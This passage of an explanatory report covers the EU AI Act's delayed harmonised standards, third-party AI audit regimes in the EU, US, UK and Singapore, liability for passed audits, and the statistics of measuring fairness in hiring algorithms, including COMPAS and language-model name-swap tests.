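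Parliament and the Council adopted the two final dates in the Commission's proposal. Rules for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, start on December 2, 2027, and rules for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws start on August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026, nine days before the original start date.

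The delay was also due to many countries being slow to appoint their regulators. The Act could legally have applied without the standards, and companies could have worked out their own ways to comply, though at greater cost and with more risk of error. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which might have weighed those savings against the harm to job applicants of waiting another sixteen months.

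CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service still counted it as the only harmonised standard under the Act. JTC 21 has published other documents, 18 in all by July according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. They include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, none of which gives a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* is a draft on cybersecurity that went to public enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. ("prEN" marks a draft.)

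| Subject | Standard | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Gives a presumption of conformity since October 14, 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Publication planned for January 2027 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Unfinished in October 2026 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Unfinished in October 2026 |
| Testing the accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Unfinished in October 2026 |
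| Bias | prEN 18283 | Unfinished in October 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Unfinished in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Unfinished in October 2026 |

The high-risk standards would not cover general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for those models. It recommends that their developers follow its code of practice, but doing so does not create a presumption of conformity.

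### No pass mark for bias or accuracy

The one finished harmonised standard does not appear to set a minimum accuracy or a maximum difference between groups. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, part of which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on responsibilities, staff competence, suppliers, changes to systems and incident reports, among other topics. Its clause on verification and validation is about a page long, in a document of more than fifty pages. An assessor could use it to establish that the vendor has a procedure for testing its program, but not that the program passed a test the public would recognise.

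The draft standard on risk management requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the summary in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. The hiring vendor's risk committee would again choose its own figure. The draft on bias could still set a limit, since its title includes the words "measures and requirements".

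Leaving numbers out is defensible because these standards apply across sectors, and a single limit would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. A difference in error rates that is tolerable in a program for sorting job applications might be intolerable in one that helps the police identify suspects. But JTC 21 could write different limits for different uses, or at least a method for deriving them.

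The omission is more awkward because the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively. An assessor can objectively confirm that a vendor wrote down a limit and stayed within it, but this doesn't show that the limit was any good, and the vendor would still have a lot of room for arbitrary choices in setting it.

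### Who should decide

Technical expertise can only partly settle how large a gap between older and younger nurses is acceptable. A statistician can estimate how many good candidates the hospital would lose by insisting on an impact ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.8. Whether to accept that loss is a moral and political question, and critics object to leaving such questions to a standards committee.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made this argument in 2021 in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They expected much of the real rule-making under the Act to happen inside CEN and CENELEC, private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Consumer and other civil society groups often lack the money and expertise to take part effectively, and the European Parliament has no veto over the result. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission notes that Parliament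 and national governments can formally object to a harmonised standard after it has been cited, but the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission's main defence is expertise. Somebody has to turn "appropriate accuracy" into instructions that an engineer can follow, and many of the people who can do that are in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and they want legal certainty. A small vendor with no legal department probably benefits most, because it can follow a published document instead of guessing what a regulator will accept. These are good arguments for letting engineers decide how to measure an error rate, but much weaker ones for letting them decide how many errors older nurses should have to accept.

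The first harmonised standard came almost 41 months after the Commission requested it, slightly longer than the AI Act took to go from proposal to publication. This counts against another claim by defenders, that committees can work faster than legislatures. Committees may do better at updating a standard once it exists, when the pace of the technology would matter most.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that the process was too secretive and that a few large companies dominated it. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in March 2024 that an "overriding public interest" justified disclosing them (Euronews, 2024). The group argued that the drafting should therefore be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the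 committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the ruling on disclosure does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. The law is less settled than the Commission implied. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not taken a position on documents from the drafting process.

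Neither side has good public evidence about who dominates JTC 21. The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But it holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An independent consultant may also have a large technology company as a client, which the complainant wanted to find out, among other things. The Commission did show that outside groups have some influence. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund their work, but the confederation's operating grant, which averages €366,000 a year, has to cover standards on every subject.

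The rush to finish the standards has made participation harder. In October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two organizations had a small group of experts take over six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well enough. In that case JTC 21 deals with the comments from the enquiry in the next version. A trade union could therefore point out a serious flaw in the bias standard, and CEN and CENELEC could still publish it without fixing the flaw. The Commission might catch the problem in its review, which makes that review more important. CEN and CENELEC call the arrangement exceptional and temporary, and they consulted the consumer, union, environmental and small-business groups first.

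European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on November 25, 2026, and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The Commission may have a chance to act on them because it has also proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standard-setting (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

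## Third-party checks in law: who must be checked and what follows

From December 2027, vendors of hiring software in the EU will have to show that their programs meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act lets them assess the programs themselves, without an outside check. AI law rarely requires outside checks, and those it does require mostly apply to a few kinds of product or to very large companies.

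| Regime | Who faces a check | Criterion | Checker | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | The company that supplies the system | The Act's requirements | The company itself | A pass lets it sell in the EU |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | The company that supplies the system | The Act's requirements | An outside body that a government has approved | The company cannot sell without a pass |
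| Digital Services Act (EU law on online platforms) | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | The Act's duties and voluntary codes | An audit firm that the platform hires | A pass gives no protection; after a failure the platform must publish a response |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill, July 2026 version) | The largest AI developers | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A private body with a federal licence | A failure can lead to an emergency order |
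| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | "Model safety" | An external auditor that the company hires | Nothing in law |
| UK assurance roadmap | Volunteers | Whatever client and checker agree | Private firms | Nothing in law |
| AI Verify (Singapore's testing framework) | Volunteers | Eleven principles, with no pass mark | The company or a tester it hires | Nothing in law |

### The EU's two routes

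Under the AI Act, most companies that supply a high-risk system use *internal control*. The company checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

The other route goes through a *notified body*, a testing or certification organisation that a member state has approved and reported to the Commission. It examines the management system and documentation, can see the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the company's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, its certificate lasts up to four years, and a company that substantially changes the system needs a new assessment.

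The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. In every area except biometrics, the company assesses its own system, a procedure called internal control. Biometrics covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. These systems may need an assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body, but a company can still assess itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover the requirements. If AI is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under its own safety law, the same assessor also checks the AI Act's requirements.

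Finishing the harmonised standards could reduce the number of outside checks. If the rules applied today, the maker of a face-recognition system would have to go to a notified body, because most of the standards do not exist yet. Once they do, the maker will be able to proceed without a notified body.

A company whose system fails its own assessment is supposed to fix the system before selling it, but doesn't have to report the failure to anyone outside. For the hiring program, the Act therefore relies on the threat of a later inspection. A national regulator can investigate, order the company to withdraw the system, and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

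A company can avoid both routes by concluding that its system is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act so that companies would no longer have to register such systems. Niestadt reports that civil society groups objected, and that the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wanted companies to notify the authorities of these decisions where necessary. The objection is reasonable because regulators would struggle to question a classification they had never seen.

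### Annual audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, has no exemption of this kind. Every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an independent firm to audit it each year. The audit covers the platform's recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what users see) and its duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections. This is probably the broadest compulsory third-party audit requirement for algorithms now in force.

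The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will act on the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. The Commission can still investigate a platform that passed the audit and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

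The criteria vary a lot in quality. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform keeps a public archive of its advertisements. But the law also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and there is no agreed threshold for deciding whether a platform did enough for teenagers. The platform and the auditor have to develop one, much as the hiring vendor's risk committee chose its own limit for the impact ratio.

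### American proposals for licensed verifiers

U.S. federal law does not require audits of AI developers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It would create *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license to check AI developers. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

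Under the draft, which prescribes no test, an organisation that wants a licence submits a plan with the benchmarks and methods it would use, and the Center decides whether the plan is adequate. Every six months the IVO would examine whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to report any material limit on what it saw. If it later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to inform the Center.

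The Center would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. That is a strong incentive to be careful, provided somebody discovers the mistake. (The draft still needed editing. One clause requires audits twice a year, while another lets the Center order them "more frequently than once every 12 months".)

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two levels of duty. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, must have its compliance audited every year and publish a redacted version of the report. Only a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at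 least $10 billion of such spending, must have an IVO assess whether its precautions are adequate.

The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would find this hard to apply. Suppose it values a model's benefits at $20 billion and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. Probably no one can estimate such a chance to within a factor of three, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree.

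An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one. A developer that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Trahan has since revised it again, this time without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two rivals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs but would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three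 had become law by early December.

States have considered narrower checks. A bill in the New York State Senate would have an outside verifier, hired by the developer, confirm that the developer follows its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could still get a clean report, just as it could get a management-system certificate.

### The White House accord

President Trump opposes federal AI legislation and has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a four-point accord on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

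The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to form an internal safety team, and to announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

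The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety". This leaves much open on the five parts of a check. The deadlines come with no definition of safety, no minimum access to models or records, no qualifications for the auditor and no duty to publish the findings. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an accountancy firm on December 30 and giving it a few policy documents. Outsiders might not be able to distinguish that company from one that did far more.

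Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and groups including Consumer Reports had asked the Senate to require independent audits against standards set by the government, because voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. The accord provides for auditors but lets the companies decide almost everything about the audits.

### Voluntary checks in Britain and Singapore

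Britain's 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance aims to improve the supply of AI checkers, but it does not oblige anyone to have a system checked. The government had already counted 524 firms offering some kind of AI assurance in Britain, 84 of them specialists, but buyers have little way to judge their quality.

The government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying methods of assurance and accrediting firms. It preferred to start with the professionals because the other two options depend more on standards that are still immature. It plans a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need, and it has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. These measures could eventually help a British hospital choose a better auditor for its hiring program, but nothing in the roadmap would require the hospital or the vendor to hire an auditor.

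Singapore's government started with a software tool, AI Verify, which it launched in 2022 and released publicly a year later. A company using it answers questions about its procedures under 11 principles and runs technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness on its own computers. The software produces a report but sets no pass mark, and its developers warn that testing does not guarantee a system is safe or free of bias. The company also supplies the data, so the hiring vendor could leave out age.

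In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that general test questions and existing data often didn't suit a particular application, so the testers had to work out what mattered in each case and create their own questions and data. They also found it useful to test the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. The pilot is good evidence that outside testing of real products is feasible, but weaker evidence about compulsory testing, because every company had volunteered.

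### The case for self-assessment

Developers are generally open to outside checks, but many want to decide when to have them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, argues that assessors can complement internal teams but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems better. Few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and without technical standards their results are hard to compare. Repeating a company's tests takes time and computing power, and may expose trade secrets.

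Trump makes the same argument more crudely, saying the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. The EU's legislators also had doubts about capacity. The AI Act's preamble says they limited the use of notified bodies, at least at first, because of professional certifiers' current experience and the different nature of the risks. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to the other seven areas, but it must consider whether enough qualified bodies exist. According to Niestadt, delays in appointing these bodies were one of the bottlenecks identified in consultations on the Act.

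The cost of a long outside audit is a serious objection for a small vendor. The Commission originally estimated that complying with the Act would cost a company at most €10,000, and later conceded that some costs could be higher. An audit would add to them. The objection is much weaker for a developer that has spent $10 billion on AI. Trade secrets are a reason to bind auditors to confidentiality, as the June House draft would, rather than to keep them out.

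The shortage of assessors is the best of these arguments, but it is partly circular, because few firms will train assessors of AI systems while nobody has to hire them. When the Digital Services Act required companies to hire auditors, large accountancy firms took on the work. This shows that firms will sell audits if the law requires them, but it doesn't show that they will do them well.

The Frontier Model Forum report also gives a strong reason not to rely on self-assessment alone. It says that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the developer ran them or unexpected sensitivity to the wording of a question. A competent and honest internal team had missed these problems.

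### What a pass is worth in law

The reward for passing affects who seeks a check and how hard they look for a lenient checker. The presumption of conformity in EU law is a modest reward, since a rejected nurse can still sue under discrimination law. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from December 9, 2026, also limit this reward. If a product breaks a safety requirement meant to prevent the injury in question, courts presume that it was defective, but they do not presume that a product meeting every requirement was sound.

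Access to a market is worth much more. A company that needs a notified body's certificate cannot sell its product without one, and under the MONITOR Act a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Rightly failing a product then prevents harm instead of punishing it afterwards, but wrongly failing one keeps a useful product off the market, so such a law needs tests that people have good reason to trust.

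Some laws and bills offer protection from liability. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence against the state if it discovers a violation through its own testing. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed to go further by giving developers who held a private body's certificate some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Obernolte's summary of the June House draft mentions immunity only for the IVO. Under that immunity, people could not sue the IVO for losses caused by a model it had audited.

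### Whether a pass should protect the company

Supporters of legal protection point out that an audit is risky for the company that commissions it. If the hiring vendor's auditor finds that the program rejects 95% of older nurses, the report may later help a nurse's lawyer, while a vendor that never commissioned an audit has no such report to hand over. Protecting companies that pass, and fix what the auditor finds, would reduce the incentive to avoid audits.

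Supporters also expect private bodies to update their methods faster than a legislature could. *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes IVOs as inherently more agile than a federal regulator. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organisations instead of fixing one testing method in law. This is a good argument for flexible methods, which the bill would allow without giving developers immunity.

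Opponents reply that the tests are too immature to settle who can sue. How much this matters depends on how many bad systems the tests miss. Suppose 100 vendors sell hiring programs, 20 of the programs discriminate unlawfully, and an audit catches 60% of those. Without legal protection, perhaps ten vendors volunteer for an audit, two of them with bad programs, and the audits catch about one. If protection persuades all 100 to take part, the audits catch 12 bad programs and the vendors fix them. The other eight pass, and the applicants they reject lose some or all of their right to compensation. If the audit caught 90%, two bad programs would get this protection, and if it caught 30%, 14 would.

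On these figures, protection prevents more discrimination, but it disadvantages the people whom the audit failed. Someone who thinks few rejected applicants would ever discover the problem, let alone win in court, may accept this trade-off. It looks much worse if bad programs come to light mainly through lawsuits.

The PIP breast implant scandal shows that a passed check can mislead. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of the French manufacturer PIP, which secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory several times but did not inspect the implants or PIP's business records. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to examine devices or make surprise visits, but that they had to act on evidence that a device might be unsafe. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland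 negligent in 2021.

The immunity in the June House draft would rule out such a case against an IVO, leaving the loss of its licence as the main sanction. Few firms could insure themselves against a share of a billion-dollar disaster, which is a practical reason for the immunity. But a cap on damages would also solve that problem, and the IVO would still be liable up to the cap.

Legislators could also limit a company's protection to what the audit covered. If an auditor compared the hiring program's selection rates for men and women, a pass might help the vendor defend against a sex discrimination claim about that version of the program, but older nurses could still sue for age discrimination. The vendor would lose the protection if it had withheld records from the auditor. This rule would give vendors more reason to ask for an audit that also covered age.

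## What it means to test whether an algorithm is fair

If a pass protects a vendor only against the claims that the audit covered, that protection depends on which measure of fairness the auditor used. The hiring program's auditor compared selection rates. Researchers have proposed many other measures, and a program can pass one and fail another. In most real cases, the vendor could not make the program pass them all, even with more work.

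### The main measures

The hospital can calculate selection rates using only a record of who applied and whom the program put forward. To calculate the other common measures, it also needs to know which applicants would have made good nurses. It can learn this about the people it hired, but not about the people it rejected.

| Measure | How to calculate it for each group |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | Applicants put forward ÷ all applicants |
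| Miss rate, or false negative rate (FNR) | Good nurses rejected ÷ all good nurses |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Unsuitable applicants put forward ÷ all unsuitable applicants |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | Good nurses put forward ÷ everyone put forward |
| Calibration | Good nurses with a given score ÷ everyone with that score |

By each measure, a program is fair if every group gets about the same figure. "Equal error rates" usually means that groups have the same miss rate and the same false positive rate. The idea behind equal precision and equal calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. A good nurse the program rejected would probably care most about the miss rate, while a recruiter with a list of names would care about precision.

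The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that four US agencies adopted in 1978. According to the federal rules of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), agencies will generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher one. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if the numbers are small. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not the law on age discrimination, so the hiring program's ratio of 0.18 for nurses over fifty would fall outside them.

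### Why a program cannot pass them all

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the hospital. It recruited the women through a nursing college and the men through a general job fair, so 500 of the women but only 200 of the men would make good ward nurses. These shares, 0.5 and 0.2, are the *base rates*. Suppose also that the program has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both sexes, which seems fair.

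The program finds 400 of the 500 good female nurses. Because its precision is 0.8, it also puts forward 100 of the 500 unsuitable women, a false positive rate of 0.20. It finds 160 of the 200 good male nurses and puts forward 40 of the 800 unsuitable men, a rate of 0.05. An unsuitable woman is therefore four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable man, although nobody designed the program to do this.

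Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relationship into one equation, where p is the base rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

The program also fails the four-fifths rule, since it puts forward 500 women and 200 men. The vendor could try to fix either problem by changing how it selects men. In each row below, the program still puts forward 500 women, with 80% precision, a 20% miss rate and a 20% false positive rate.

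| What the vendor equalises | Men put forward | Precision for men | Miss rate for men | False positive rate for men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 200 | 80% | 20% | 5% | 0.40 |
| Both error rates | 320 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Selection rates (best case) | 500 | 40% | 0% | 38% | 1.00 |

The vendor has to add 120 unsuitable men to the list to equalise the error rates this way. A recruiter who noticed that only half the men on the list were suitable would have a reason to discount all of them. Equal selection rates make this worse, because even a program that found every suitable man would have to fill the other 300 places with unsuitable ones.

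Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They required calibration in each group, the same average score for good candidates in both groups, and the same average score for unsuitable candidates in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of good nurses and y that of unsuitable applicants. Then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for the women, and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2 for the men. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the program can meet all three conditions only if it never makes a mistake.

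So a program can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. It can come close only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so a panel of human recruiters faces the same limit.

### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict was behind a public argument about COMPAS, a program that scores American criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and looked up which defendants had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants had received such a score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those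 with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool's precision was similar for both groups. ProPublica's own figures were 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Both sides' numbers were roughly right. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, Chouldechova's equation rules out COMPAS having equal precision, miss rates and false positive rates for both groups. If it had had the same precision (61%) and miss rate (37%) for both, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%, leaving most of the gap that ProPublica found.

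*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also made a mistake with its data, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected the precision figures but had little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

How the score is used may help settle who was right about fairness, since the mathematics alone doesn't. Chouldechova showed that if a high score leads to a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that black defendants who would not have reoffended get harsher penalties, on average, than similar white defendants. That seems a strong reason to care about false positives in sentencing. If officials instead use the score to decide who gets extra support, a false positive gives someone help they didn't need, so the same gap would matter much less.

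### How many applicants an auditor needs

An auditor can find out what the program did last year by counting its decisions, but has only a sample to work from when judging how it treats applicants in general. Suppose the program selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is exactly 0.80, and selecting one fewer woman would lower it to 0.78.

Statisticians usually estimate the uncertainty on the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of about √(1/50 − 1/100 + 1/40 − 1/100), or 0.158. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 1.09. The result is compatible with a program that strongly favours men and with one that slightly favours women.

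With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 0.78 and 0.83. The auditor can now be confident that the program selects men more often, but still can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below the pass mark of 0.8, which is harder to determine the closer the ratio is to 0.8.

The hospital's auditor found a ratio of 0.88 for men, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.11, so the audit is weak evidence about next year's applicants even if nothing else changes. The ratio for applicants over fifty was 0.18, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.32. Only 200 people were over fifty, but the gap is large enough to show in a small sample.

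Very large samples create a different problem, because they make trivial gaps statistically significant. American courts use both the four-fifths rule and significance tests, and the two often lead to opposite conclusions.

The impact ratio also depends on the cut-off. Suppose men and women both average 0.50 on the hiring program's score, but the men's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the women's 0.15. If the scores follow a normal curve, half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio at that cut-off is 1. If the hospital instead interviews only people who score above 0.65, it will interview about 16% of the women and 0.1% of the men.

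New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools use the median in this way when a tool produces scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, tested the method on ten models from a recruitment company, with data on more than 77,000 candidates. They checked each model for sex and for ethnicity. In three of these 20 checks, the company's actual cut-off broke the four-fifths rule for some group, but the median test did not detect it. An auditor should therefore use the employer's actual cut-off, although the employer can change it soon afterwards.

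### Why nobody can test every subgroup

A program can select men and women at the same rate, and older and younger people at the same rate, but still select older men far less often than younger men. Suppose 250 people apply from each combination of sex and age group. The program selects half of the younger men and half of the older women, but only a tenth of the older men and a tenth of the younger women. The selection rate is 30% for men, women, older people and younger people, so the impact ratios for sex and age separately are 1, but the ratio for older men compared with younger men is 0.2.

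New York's law requires auditors to check combinations of sex and ethnicity. Adding five age bands, six religions and disability status to two sexes and seven ethnic groups makes 840 groups, so a hospital with 1,000 applicants would average about one person per group. Even if two groups had ten people each, and five were selected from one and four from the other, the 95% interval for the impact ratio would run from 0.30 to 2.13.

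More data would help with this, but testing many groups produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 groups that the program treats identically, and accepts a 5% chance of error each time, there is a 64% chance of at least one apparent case of bias. Stricter tests reduce false alarms but miss more real gaps. The practical solution is to choose a limited number of groups in advance, based on the law and on who is likely to be harmed, and to name them in the report. Someone has to choose those groups, and auditors often lack the demographic data needed to test them.

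### When the records are wrong

Every measure in the first table except the selection rate depends on records of who turned out to be good. Suppose 50 of 100 older nurses and 50 of 100 younger nurses are good, but the hospital's managers underrate older staff and record only 30 of the 50 good older nurses as good. A program that learns to reproduce these records puts forward 30 older nurses and 50 younger ones. Measured against the records, it makes no errors for either group, but it has missed 40% of the good older nurses.

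A simple comparison of selection rates would have revealed this, since the impact ratio is 0.6. Error rates can account for merit only as somebody recorded it, even though including merit makes them look more sophisticated.

The best-known real case is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it predicted how much patients would cost rather than how ill they were. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who got extra help, and correcting the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5%. An auditor who compared the scores with later costs would have found them fairly accurate for both races.

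Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain such cases with the idea of a *construct*, which comes from psychology and the social sciences. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as illness, risk or merit, so a developer measures something else and assumes that the two are closely related. The harm often comes from that assumption. COMPAS's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If police arrest black people more readily than others for the same behaviour, some of COMPAS's apparent accuracy in predicting reoffending comes from predicting police behaviour.

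Jacobs and Wallach apply the same reasoning to fairness, which is also a construct. One test of a measure is *convergent validity*, whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Fairness measures based on precision disagree with those based on error rates, which would normally suggest a fault in one of them. Jacobs and Wallach argue that they disagree because they measure different ideas of fairness, and that choosing between those ideas is a dispute about values. An auditor can therefore use better statistics to measure the size of a gap, but not to decide whether that gap is the one that matters.

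### Testing language models

Large language models can read a whole application and comment on it, so auditors can give them the name-swapping test that researchers have long used on human employers. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran this test on applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each application, with names and pronouns suggesting different races and sexes, and had eight models of the time rate them. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Other researchers had found gaps in the opposite direction, so results from one task may not transfer to another.

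This method has an advantage over comparing selection rates because the two applications differ only in the name. But a program that deletes names before reading would pass automatically, even though it could still infer an applicant's sex or race from other details, such as a college or a gap in employment. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns had little effect on the adverse impact in their own data.

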